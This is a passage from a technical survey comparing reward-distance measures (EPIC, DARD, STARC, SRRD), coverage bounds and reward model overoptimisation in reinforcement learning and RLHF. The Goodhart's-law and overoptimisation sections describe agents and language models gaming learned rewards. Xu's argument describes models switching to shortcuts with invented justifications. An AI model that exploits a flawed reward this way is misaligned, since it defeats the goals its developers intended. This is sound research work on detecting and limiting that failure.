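S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. DARD does not avoid impossible transitions entirely, because the last term pairs S′ with S″, which may not be able to follow S′. After a winning gamble from state 1, for example, that term still includes the impossible transition of staying in state 1 and ending up in state 2.

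Both standard forms remove shaping but not redistribution. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced in September 2023, removes both. It is a family of measures:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)))

Here c is a canonicalisation such as value-adjusted levelling, n is a norm that measures the size of the canonical form, and m is either a norm of the difference or a measure that equals such a norm up to constant factors. If the canonical form is zero everywhere, it is not divided by its norm.

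Levelling the true reward with a policy that takes each action half the time gives (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25). Dividing this vector by its length, 0.5, gives (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). If the payoff is 40 instead of 4, the same steps give (−0.69, 0.69, −0.16, 0.16), which is 0.56 away from the true reward's vector.

The next table halves the STARC distances so that all three measures run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the largest drop in true return that a change of policy can cause without lowering the return under the other reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst true returns.

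| Reward compared with the true one | EPIC | DARD | STARC | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the true reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped with Φ(1) = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoffs 10 and −6 instead of 0 and 4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff 40 instead of 4 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this environment, EPIC and DARD place a harmless redistribution of reward much further from the true reward than a change that can lose the agent a fifth of the available return.

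### Upper and lower bounds on the loss

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues use two conditions to judge a distance. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the true return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂, when π₂ has at least as high a return under the learned reward. Soundness means that a small distance rules out a large loss of this kind. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for every two rewards, some such move loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A large distance then means that a large loss is possible. Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if each makes all policies equally good.

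These conditions cover all policies, including those of an agent whose training stops early. With a payoff of 40 instead of 4, such an agent can lose true return even though the optimal policy is unchanged. The table's loss of 0.21, from a true return of 2.88 to 2.67, comes from switching between two policies with the same learned return. The switch is from a policy that gambles 85% of the time in state 1 and always in state 2 to one that always gambles in state 1 and stays in state 2.

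All STARC distances are sound. The proof first bounds how much the returns can differ. If two standardised rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, the returns of any policy differ by at most u = δ/(1 − γ). Then

J₁(π₁) ≤ J₂(π₁) + u ≤ J₂(π₂) + u ≤ J₁(π₂) + 2u

so the loss is at most 2u. To return to the original scale, the proof multiplies the loss by the size of R₁'s canonical form. The gap between the best and worst returns is itself a norm on canonical forms, and on a finite-dimensional space any two norms agree up to constant factors. The gap can therefore replace the size, which gives the inequality above.

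The proof of completeness, like the one about policy orderings, compares the directions in which J₁ and J₂ increase fastest on the space of occupancy measures. If the STARC distance between two rewards is d, the angle between these directions is at least a constant times d. If the angle is at most 90 degrees, J₂ stays constant along some line across a small ball of occupancy measures, while J₁ changes in proportion to the sine of the angle. If the angle is greater than 90 degrees, some moves raise J₂ while lowering J₁, so the possible loss is even larger.

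Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Each bounds the same worst-case loss from above and below, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) d₂, and the same holds with the two exchanged. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues conclude that no one should expect to improve on STARC substantially. This is true up to the constants, but the theorem does not limit their size, and a factor of ten matters to a user who wants to know how much return is at risk. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions.

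### The dispute over EPIC

EPIC is not sound by this definition in any environment. Adding the same large redistribution to two opposite rewards produces a counterexample. In the two-state example, suppose staying in state 1 gives 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. Gambling from state 1 gives 100 or −96 under the first and 100 or −104 under the second. The averages for gambling are 2 and −2, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. But the large values dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only 0.014.

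Gleave and colleagues had proved a regret bound of their own. If π_A and π_B are optimal for rewards A and B, then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖ measures the size of reward A. K measures coverage. At every time step, neither optimal policy may make any transition more than K times as probable as it is in the coverage distribution. The bound does not contradict the counterexample, because redistribution can make ‖R_A‖ as large as one likes without changing any return. In the counterexample, K is 8 and the bound exceeds 100, while the true loss is 1, the whole gap between the best and worst policy. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues prove that a bound of this type also holds for policies that are not optimal, but they consider it uninformative because it compares the loss with the size of the reward and not with the return at stake.

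The best defence of EPIC is that it is meant to remain valid when the transition probabilities change. The payoffs (10, −6) are harmless in the original environment, but they halve the agent's return when a gamble from state 1 lands in state 2 three times in four. The EPIC distance of 0.91 is therefore a fair warning to a user who does not know where the reward will be used. The STARC distance of 0 applies only to the original environment, and it is 0.97 when calculated for the new one.

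Skalse, Farnik and colleagues reply that a user can always calculate the distance for the environment where the agent will act, and that levelling needs only samples from it. That works if the user has access to that environment. They also show that EPIC can be too strict even for a user who must allow for every environment. Suppose only gambling from state 1 earns a reward, and its two outcomes give 1 and 0.1 under one reward function and 0.1 and 1 under the other. Whatever the transition probabilities are, a policy scores higher under both functions the more often it gambles in state 1, so the two functions always rank policies the same way. Yet the EPIC distance between them is 0.74.

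Gleave and colleagues had already observed that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If actions do not affect the next state and the reward does not depend on the action, all policies have the same return, so regret is zero however different the two rewards are. STARC can give a lower bound because it is defined for one environment at a time.

DARD uses the transition probabilities, but Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for it. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues show that DARD is not complete in every environment. In their counterexample, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle, and two rewards differ only on impossible transitions. The DARD distance between the rewards is positive even though every policy has the same return under both.

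### Tests with a known true reward

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a ball must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models on synthetic data from the true reward, then trained agents on each model in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward for two coverage distributions, and the average true return over nine training runs.

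| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, random and expert mixed | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
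| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return in both mazes, but the method can fail, as it did with Mirage. A random policy rarely reaches the distant spot, so under random coverage Mirage has a smaller distance to the true reward than any learned reward does. Yet an agent trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward. The expert avoids the spot even more reliably, and under expert coverage alone the distance was 0.00005. The error was detectable only when the coverage mixed both policies.

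Another weakness of the two adversarial rewards was that new agents trained on the finished rewards failed. A standard check could have missed this because the policies trained alongside the rewards reached returns of −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, close to the return of an agent trained on the true reward.

Wulfe and colleagues found that EPIC can fail on learned rewards because of the impossible transitions. In Reacher, where a simulated robot arm must touch a target, agents trained on a regression model had a true return of 82.3, and agents trained on a model fitted to comparisons had 32.8. With random coverage, EPIC put the worse model slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165, than the better one, at 0.182. DARD ranked them correctly, with the better model at 0.050 and the worse at 0.064, but a reader could not tell from such a small gap that one agent's return was less than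 half the other's. In a second environment, where an agent avoids bouncing balls, a good regression model was 0.69 from the true reward according to EPIC and 0.03 according to DARD.

DARD performed well there even with a learned model of the environment, but Wulfe and colleagues report that it is unreliable where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards. This happens in robotics when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly with distance. The standard form then removes what neighbouring transitions have in common and leaves little except noise.

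Skalse, Farnik and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2023. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95, in which each action could lead to about five states on average. For each environment, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards and took 16 steps in a straight line from one reward of each pair to the other, because nearly all the pairs would otherwise have been far apart. For each of the resulting 49,152 comparisons, they trained an optimal policy for each reward and measured how much return it lost under the other reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns.

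They then calculated how strongly each of 223 measures correlated with this regret. The table shows some of the results. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The last two columns use the same norm to remove the scale and to measure the distance.

| Standard form | L2, scale not removed | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
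| EPIC | 0.122 | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.125 | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| Levelling (STARC) | 0.146 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The published versions of EPIC and DARD are in the L2 column. Levelling beat both with either norm, but the choice of norm also mattered. Combining DARD's standard form with an L1 norm for scale and a distance weighted by transition probabilities raised its correlation to 0.861, above the 0.856 of levelling with L2. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a form of levelling that removes shaping but not redistribution, again with a weighted distance. Such a distance gives impossible transitions no weight and unlikely ones little, which may remove much of the effect of redistribution.

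The correlations of the STARC distances in the experiment ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. These distances are all equivalent up to constants, so the constants matter in practice. The experiment considered only optimal policies, so it did not test the bounds for arbitrary ones. Its random rewards varied freely with the next state, which favours measures that remove redistribution. Levelling might help less in a task where the reward hardly depends on the outcome of an action.

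The distance is hard to estimate in continuous environments. In Reacher, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues estimated STARC distances from the true reward by training a neural network to approximate the value function and sampling transitions. The largest possible distance on their scale is 2.

| Reward | Estimated distance | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0.897 | 0 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | 1.257 | small |
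| Random reward | 1.378 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.706 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but an equivalent reward appears to be nearly halfway to the opposite one. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues attribute this to noise, which adds to the distance instead of averaging out. A user could still use such estimates to rank several learned rewards, but a distance of 0.9 would not show whether a particular reward is good or bad.

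Later work has used these distances for other purposes. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) describes a method that minimises the EPIC distance during learning. Skalse and Abate use STARC distances to study when a slightly wrong model of behaviour leads to only a slightly wrong reward.

### When few transitions are available

All three measures need averages over many transitions, but a log may contain only a small share of them. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) tested how missing transitions affect EPIC. They took a reward of 1 everywhere in an environment with eight states and shaped it with 1,000 random potentials. With every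 transition available, the standard form was always the same. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing. Because the true reward was constant, nearly all of what EPIC measured in those cases was shaping it had failed to remove.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses more averages, based on the transitions that the sample contains:

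C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γ R(S₃, A, S₄) + γ² R(S₁, A, S₅) − γ R(S₂, A, S₆) + γ R(S₃, A, S₆) − γ² R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ follows s′, S₂ follows s, S₃ is any starting state in the sample, and S₄ follows S₃. S₅ and S₆ follow S₁ and S₂ respectively. The potentials of S₁ to S₄ remain after the first three averages, and the other four averages cancel them. Most of these averages need only transitions that the agent can make, which the sample is more likely to contain.

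Nyanhongo and colleagues also bound the leftover shaping relative to the largest value the standard form could have. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. SRRD's bound is lower than DARD's only because the largest possible value grows with the number of terms, and SRRD has eight terms while the other two have four. Without dividing by that value, the bound is about 2.7M for both SRRD and DARD, and 4M for EPIC. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer SRRD to DARD, and the case for SRRD depends on the experiments.

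In one experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues used sampled transitions to compare two equivalent rewards, whose correct distance is 0, on a 20-by-20 grid. The shaping was between one and five times as large as the reward. They varied the number of sampled runs from 1 to 2,000 and repeated each comparison 200 times. SRRD approached 0 with far fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the sample never covered more than 10% of all combinations, and EPIC did barely better than a plain correlation that ignores shaping.

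Another test used the distances to guess which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. It covered seven domains, including the video game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. For hand-written rewards in the grid, SRRD was right 75.8% of the time, EPIC 69.3% and DARD 70.0%. This shows that SRRD is better at grouping similar rewards, but not that it predicts regret better.

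The comparison leaves out STARC. Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that levelling needs a value function for every reward, and that calculating one can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is supposed to avoid. This is a fair objection in large environments, where the Reacher results suggest the value function is also hard to estimate well.

### Comparing rankings of trajectories

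A simpler approach is to check whether two rewards put the same trajectories in the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient for this. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula for a set of pairs that a person has judged:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It depends only on the order, so the reward's scale does not affect it. Shaping does not affect it either if all trajectories start in the same state and never end.

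Three trajectories from state 1 show the coefficient's strengths and weaknesses. An agent that wins immediately and stays in state 2 has a true return of 4, one that stays in state 1 forever has 2, and one that always loses has 0. If the learned reward has a payoff of 1.5 instead of 4, staying ranks above winning, so two of the three pairs agree with the true order and the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. With a payoff of 40, all three pairs agree and the coefficient is 1. But adding a trajectory that wins only on the third attempt lowers it to 0.67, because this trajectory is worse than staying under the true reward and better under the payoff of 40. The coefficient therefore depends on which trajectories the user compares.

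Redistribution can make the coefficient misleading. The payoffs (10, −6) reverse the order of the first three trajectories and make the coefficient −1, although every policy has exactly its true return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* defines the coefficient for probability distributions over trajectories. The problem arises when comparing single trajectories, and comparing the distributions that policies produce would avoid it.

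*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the coefficient on single trajectories to test a method that learns rewards without running an agent. Language models propose measurable features, such as the share of people in a critical condition during a pandemic. A judge then compares imagined outcomes, and the method fits a weight for each feature. The tests cover pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. The researchers chose the coefficient because training agents in these environments takes a lot of computation and finding optimal policies is infeasible.

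For each true reward, they ranked 500 trajectories under the true and learned rewards. When a language model judged the outcomes from a realistic description of the goal, the coefficient for the first insulin reward was 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. For the second insulin reward, the coefficients were 0.89 and 0.79. On one of the traffic rewards, the method did worse than the directly written reward. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the standard error of the 0.27 is 0.29.

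The 500 trajectories came from agents at different stages of training on the true reward. They show how the learned reward ranks attempts at the right goal, but they may include few of the situations that an agent trained on the learned reward would seek out, so a reward like Mirage could score well on them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used these 500 trajectories in a separate test with simulated human judgements, to translate the true reward into judgements of imagined outcomes. That test was therefore not independent of its training data.

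### When the true reward is unknown

Outside simulations, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a substitute from a large set of human data and comparing cheaper models with it. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the substitute is within 0.1 of the truth and a new model is within 0.05 of the substitute, the new model is within 0.15 of the truth. But establishing the 0.1 bound requires queries to the true reward.

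They also suggest comparing models that different methods have produced, since a reward that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share data or assumptions, because they may share an error, such as a preference for long answers.

The trajectory alignment coefficient is the easiest of these measures to use in practice because it needs only a person's judgements. It measures how well a reward agrees with those judgements, so if the person saw only part of what happened or misjudged it, a perfect coefficient would mean that the reward has reproduced the mistake.

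A user can also measure the distances between the rewards that fit the data. If the model of behaviour is correct, the true reward is one of them, so any reward the user picks from the set is at most the largest of these distances from the true one. For a soft-optimal agent with a known entropy weight, the largest STARC distance is zero in the original environment, because all the rewards that fit the data rank policies the same way. For an agent that always takes the optimal action, it can be large. In the two-state example, suppose the observer knows every reward except the payoff for winning from state 1. Any payoff above 8/3 makes it optimal to always gamble, as the agent does, and two reward functions with such payoffs can have a STARC distance of almost 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1.

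## Error on the training data and loss after optimisation

Developers usually test a learned reward by measuring its error on held-out data. These data come from the same source as the training data, so the test measures the reward's accuracy only on behaviour from that source. An agent trained on the reward will behave differently. Skalse and colleagues give this shift as a reason to use STARC instead of a test set to compare rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where a reward model can predict preferences well for one set of answers but badly for the answers that a language model gives after being trained with that reward model.

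The average error weights each state-action pair by its share of the data, d(s, a):

average error = Σ d(s, a) |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|, with the sum over s and a

Here R is the true reduced reward and R̂ is the learned one.

### Harmless large errors and harmful small ones

A learned reward can have a low average error on the training data and a high loss after optimisation, or a high error and a low loss. The next table shows two learned rewards for the two-state example, where the true reward vector is (1, 2, 0, 0) and the best possible return is 3.

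| Learned reward | Share of the data | Average error | True return of its best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 25% for each pair | 0.75 | 3 |
| (3, 2, 0, 0) | 1% for staying in state 1, 33% for each other pair | 0.02 | 2 |

The first is the anchored reward, which differs from the true reward only by potential shaping and therefore causes no loss. The second matches the true reward except that it gives 3 instead of 1 for staying in state 1. An agent that maximises it stays in state 1 forever, which gives a return of 6 under the learned reward but only 2 under the true reward, the lowest of any policy.

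Putting both rewards in canonical form solves only one of these problems. After levelling with the policy that always gambles, the anchored reward's error falls to 0, but the other reward's error is still 0.02. That error is small because the data rarely include the pair that the agent ends up choosing all the time.

The direction of the error also matters. If the learned reward for staying in state 1 were −1 instead of 3, the average error would again be 0.02, but the agent would always gamble and lose nothing. Optimisation favours pairs whose learned reward is too high, so errors that cancel out on the training data need not cancel out after it.

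### The coverage bound

The return of a policy is the sum of its occupancies times the rewards, so the gap between its learned and true returns is

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ η(s, a) [R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)], with the sum over s and a

where η is the occupancy measure of π. Multiplying and dividing each term by d(s, a) turns the right-hand side into a weighted version of the average error, with weights η(s, a)/d(s, a). If C(π) is the largest of these ratios, then

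|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ C(π) × average error

In the example, an agent that stays in state 1 makes 2 discounted visits to a pair that makes up 1% of the data, so C is 2/0.01 = 200. The bound is 200 × 0.02 = 4, which equals the gap between 6 and 2.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) states the inequality behind this bound in a general form and calls the largest ratio the concentrability coefficient. The paper's occupancies sum to 1, so the ratio in the example is 100 and the remaining factor of 2 comes from 1/(1 − γ). When the inequality is written with the root mean squared error, it uses the square root of the ratio. That error is 0.2 in the example, so the bound is again 2 × √100 × 0.2 = 4.

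A user mainly wants to know how much return the agent loses. Let π⋆ be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned one. Since π̂ has at least as high a learned return as π⋆, the loss cannot exceed the sum of the errors in their two returns:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ [C(π⋆) + C(π̂)] × average error

A learner that simply maximises the learned reward can therefore still do badly when the data cover the best policy well. In the example, C(π⋆) is only about 4.5, because two thirds of the data are gambles. The loss occurs because the data cover π̂ poorly.

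A cautious learner can manage with less. If it lowers each learned reward by as much as that reward might be too high, it gambles as long as it subtracts more than 1.5 from the reward for staying in state 1 and little from the others. Rawat cites a theorem by Rashidinejad and others that coverage of the optimal policy is necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed log. Without that coverage, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that produced the log. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this kind of guarantee to comparisons by optimising for the worst case among rewards that fit the data. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues object that an algorithm of this kind by Zhan and others is computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models.

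### What full coverage buys and what it costs

If every state-action pair makes up a large enough share of the data, the bound holds for all policies at once. In the two-state example with 25% of the data for each pair, no policy has a ratio above 2/0.25 = 8. If the average error is 0.01, every policy's return is therefore accurate to within 0.08.

This guarantee weakens quickly as the environment grows. With 100 states, 10 actions, a discount of 0.9 and an equal share of the data for every state-action pair, the ratio can reach 10,000. An average error of 0.01 then allows a gap of 100, which is ten times the largest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

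Full coverage is unattainable for language models. Song and colleagues point out that it holds if the policy that produced the training answers gives every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token answers, so C would have to be at least that large.

The problem is less severe than it looks from these numbers, for two reasons. First, the data need to cover only state-action pairs, not whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie give the example of a single state with two actions. Random behaviour produces any particular sequence of 20 actions only once in about a million attempts, but half of the data concern each action, which is enough to evaluate every policy. Second, rewards often have structure. If the true and learned rewards are both weighted sums of known features, the data need to vary only in the feature directions that the new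 policy uses. A few short taxi rides can then determine the value of a ride longer than any in the data, provided that the value is proportional to distance.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can calculate the ratio for the optimal policy exactly from data, because the optimal policy is unknown. The ratio for a newly trained policy is easier to examine. For a language model, the developer can compute the probability of each sampled answer under both the new and old policies.

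### Goodhart's law in small environments

A partly trained agent can have a higher true return than a fully trained one. Suppose the learned reward in the two-state example is correct except that staying in state 2 gives 0.6 instead of 0. The next table shows Boltzmann-rational agents with this reward, from random to optimal behaviour.

| β | Gambles in state 1 | Gambles in state 2 | Learned return | True return |
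|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 74% | 43% | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 96% | 31% | 3.01 | 2.77 |
| 20 | 100% | 6% | 3.06 | 2.69 |
| no limit | 100% | 0% | 3.07 | 2.67 |

The learned return keeps rising, while the true return rises and then falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where a high learned reward is associated with real quality early in training and with superficial features later.

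Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such a drop occurs. They used grids with sides of up to 14 cells, grids with a cliff, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states, and varied the discount from 0.5 to 0.99. In each environment they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and interpolated linearly towards the other to get progressively worse proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength, using soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies. The true return rose and then dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

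This figure includes drops of any size and depends on how the experimenters generated the proxies. It shows that drops are common among random rewards in many kinds of environment, but it isn't an estimate of how often a reward learned from people would cause a drop.

Their explanation is geometric. The occupancy measures of all policies form a shape with flat sides, and each reward's return rises fastest in one fixed direction across it. In the two-state example, the shape is a triangle with a corner for each of three policies: always gamble, gamble in state 1 and stay in state 2, and stay in state 1. With the learned reward from the table, the directions for the true and learned returns are 62 degrees apart. An agent that starts from random behaviour and follows the learned direction raises both returns, because the angle is below 90 degrees.

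After a while, the agent reaches the side of the triangle where it always gambles in state 1, and its true return is then 2.75. It can now raise the learned return only by moving along this side, towards always staying in state 2, which lowers the true return to 2.67. In larger environments the agent may meet many such boundaries, and each change of direction can cause the true return to start falling. The risk is lower when the angle between the true and learned rewards is small.

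Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. If the user knows that the angle is at most θ, the agent should stop when

(gain in learned return) / (distance moved between occupancy measures) < sin θ × size of the learned reward

The size is the length of the reward vector after removing the part that does not affect the policy ordering. If a step's gain per unit of distance is above the threshold, the step increases the return under every reward within the angle θ, while a gain below it means the return falls under at least one of them. In the example, the threshold is 0.38, and the gain per unit of distance is 0.43 inside the triangle and 0.08 along the side. The rule therefore stops the agent at the side, before the true return falls.

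In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in the true reward. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. A user without access to the true reward has to estimate θ, and too low an estimate can remove the protection entirely.

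### Overoptimised reward models

Gao and others studied the same effect in language models. Karwowski and colleagues report that Gao's group trained a reward model on labels from a "gold standard" reward, then optimised a language model against that reward model. The gold-standard score rose and then fell. The fall was smaller with larger reward models and more training data.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated rounds of training solve the problem. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions, and a reference reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges. They trained a smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on the resulting comparisons, then optimised the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random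 seeds for nearly every method.

They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average log ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, taken over the policy's own answers. In the first round, the reference score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, and became negative. A divergence of 200 means that some answers are at least e²⁰⁰ (more than 10⁸⁶) times as likely as before, and the coverage bound guarantees nothing at such a ratio.

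By the fourth round, all methods of combining the comparisons kept the score positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of fixed size from all rounds, took less compute but was less effective. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

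Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised in the second round, and its average reference score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

Averaging several reward models is another possible defence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that models with similar performance on their training data can score unfamiliar answers very differently, so disagreement between them is a warning. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the small models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one, but combining the larger models helped more.

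Average scores can hide differences among the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on optimisation. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions of scores. They scaled the scores of each reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a change of units or an added constant makes no difference. They then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are the same:

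discrepancy² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(r, q)]

Here r and r′ are scores from one model, q and q′ are scores from the other, and k is a function that is largest when its two arguments are equal. The discrepancy between the learned and reference models rose again at high divergence in every round, fastest in the first.

A serious weakness of this measure is that it compares how often each score occurs, not which answers receive it. If a reward's scores are symmetric around their mean, the reward and its negative have a discrepancy of zero, although they rank all answers in opposite orders. Scaling also does not remove terms that depend only on the prompt, which Bradley–Terry comparisons cannot determine. The collapse of the reference score is therefore the stronger evidence, although the reference is a learned model and not a person's actual preferences.

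### Jumps in the optimal policy

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that optimal values change gradually with the reward, but optimal behaviour can change suddenly. If no reward changes by more than ε, no policy's return changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of ε at every step. The optimal values therefore change by at most this amount too. The optimal action can still switch when two actions are tied or nearly tied.

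In the two-state example, this happens when the learned reward for staying in state 1 passes 1.5. At 1.49, the agent always gambles, and its true return is 3. At 1.51, it stays in state 1, and its true return falls to 2, even though the best return under the learned reward rises only from 3 to 3.02.

The jump causes a large loss here because the learned reward is already wrong by about 0.5. If every reward is accurate to within ε, the loss can't exceed 2ε/(1 − γ), however abruptly the policy changes. If the true reward for staying had been 1.49, the switch would have caused a loss of only 0.02. A jump between nearly tied actions is therefore dangerous only if the learned reward leaves out something that distinguishes them.

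Xu argues that this is common in language models. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, sound reasoning and a shortcut with an invented justification can receive the same reward. A slight change in the reward can then switch the model from one to the other. Developers can use this sensitivity to encourage behaviour they want, such as the correct format, by adding a small bonus for it. The theory shows that ties can produce such jumps, but not that a tie caused any particular failure, and Xu mostly applies it to failures that other researchers had already reported.

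An entropy bonus removes the jump. With an entropy weight of 1, changing the reward for staying from 1.49 to 1.51 lowers the probability of gambling in state 1 only from 48.5% to 48.0%. The true return is about 2.51 in both cases, below the 3 that an optimal agent earns before the jump.

### Staying near the reference policy

The usual penalty for language models is a weight λ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/λ), then divides by a constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, which makes its coverage easy to bound. If all learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, both the multiplier and the constant lie between 1 and exp(1/λ). Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, conclude that each answer's probability changes by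 at most a factor of exp(1/λ) in either direction.

If the training answers came from the reference policy, this number can replace C in the coverage bound. With λ = 1, the learned reward of the final policy is off by at most 2.7 times the average error on the training answers. With λ = 0.1, the limit rises to about 22,000 times that average error.

The same limit also restricts improvement. With λ = 1, if the reference gives an answer 1% of the time, the trained policy can give it at most 2.7% of the time, even if it is by far the best answer. Song and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that grows with the coverage ratio and the square root of the mean squared reward error. However, they measure the loss after subtracting the penalty, so the bound compares the trained policy with the best compromise between reward and closeness to the reference, not with the best policy overall.

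A low average divergence is also not enough by itself. Song and colleagues point out that a policy can still make a few answers far more likely than the reference does. For example, it can give 1% of its probability to an answer that is 22,000 times less likely under the reference and still have a divergence below 0.1. Their theorem therefore assumes that the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities is moderate for all policies within a certain divergence of the reference.

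DPO has this penalty built into its formula, but applies it only to answers in the data. Song and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers, only two of which the reference ever gives. Suppose the reward implied by the trained policy is too low by 0.1 for both of these answers, with λ = 1. The policy can then give them about 90% of its probability in total and the remaining 10% to the third answer, which nobody has judged, and this makes the policy's divergence from the reference infinite.

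They propose adding a penalty calculated on fresh answers from the current policy, a step that needs no new human labels. In a test on summarising posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%.

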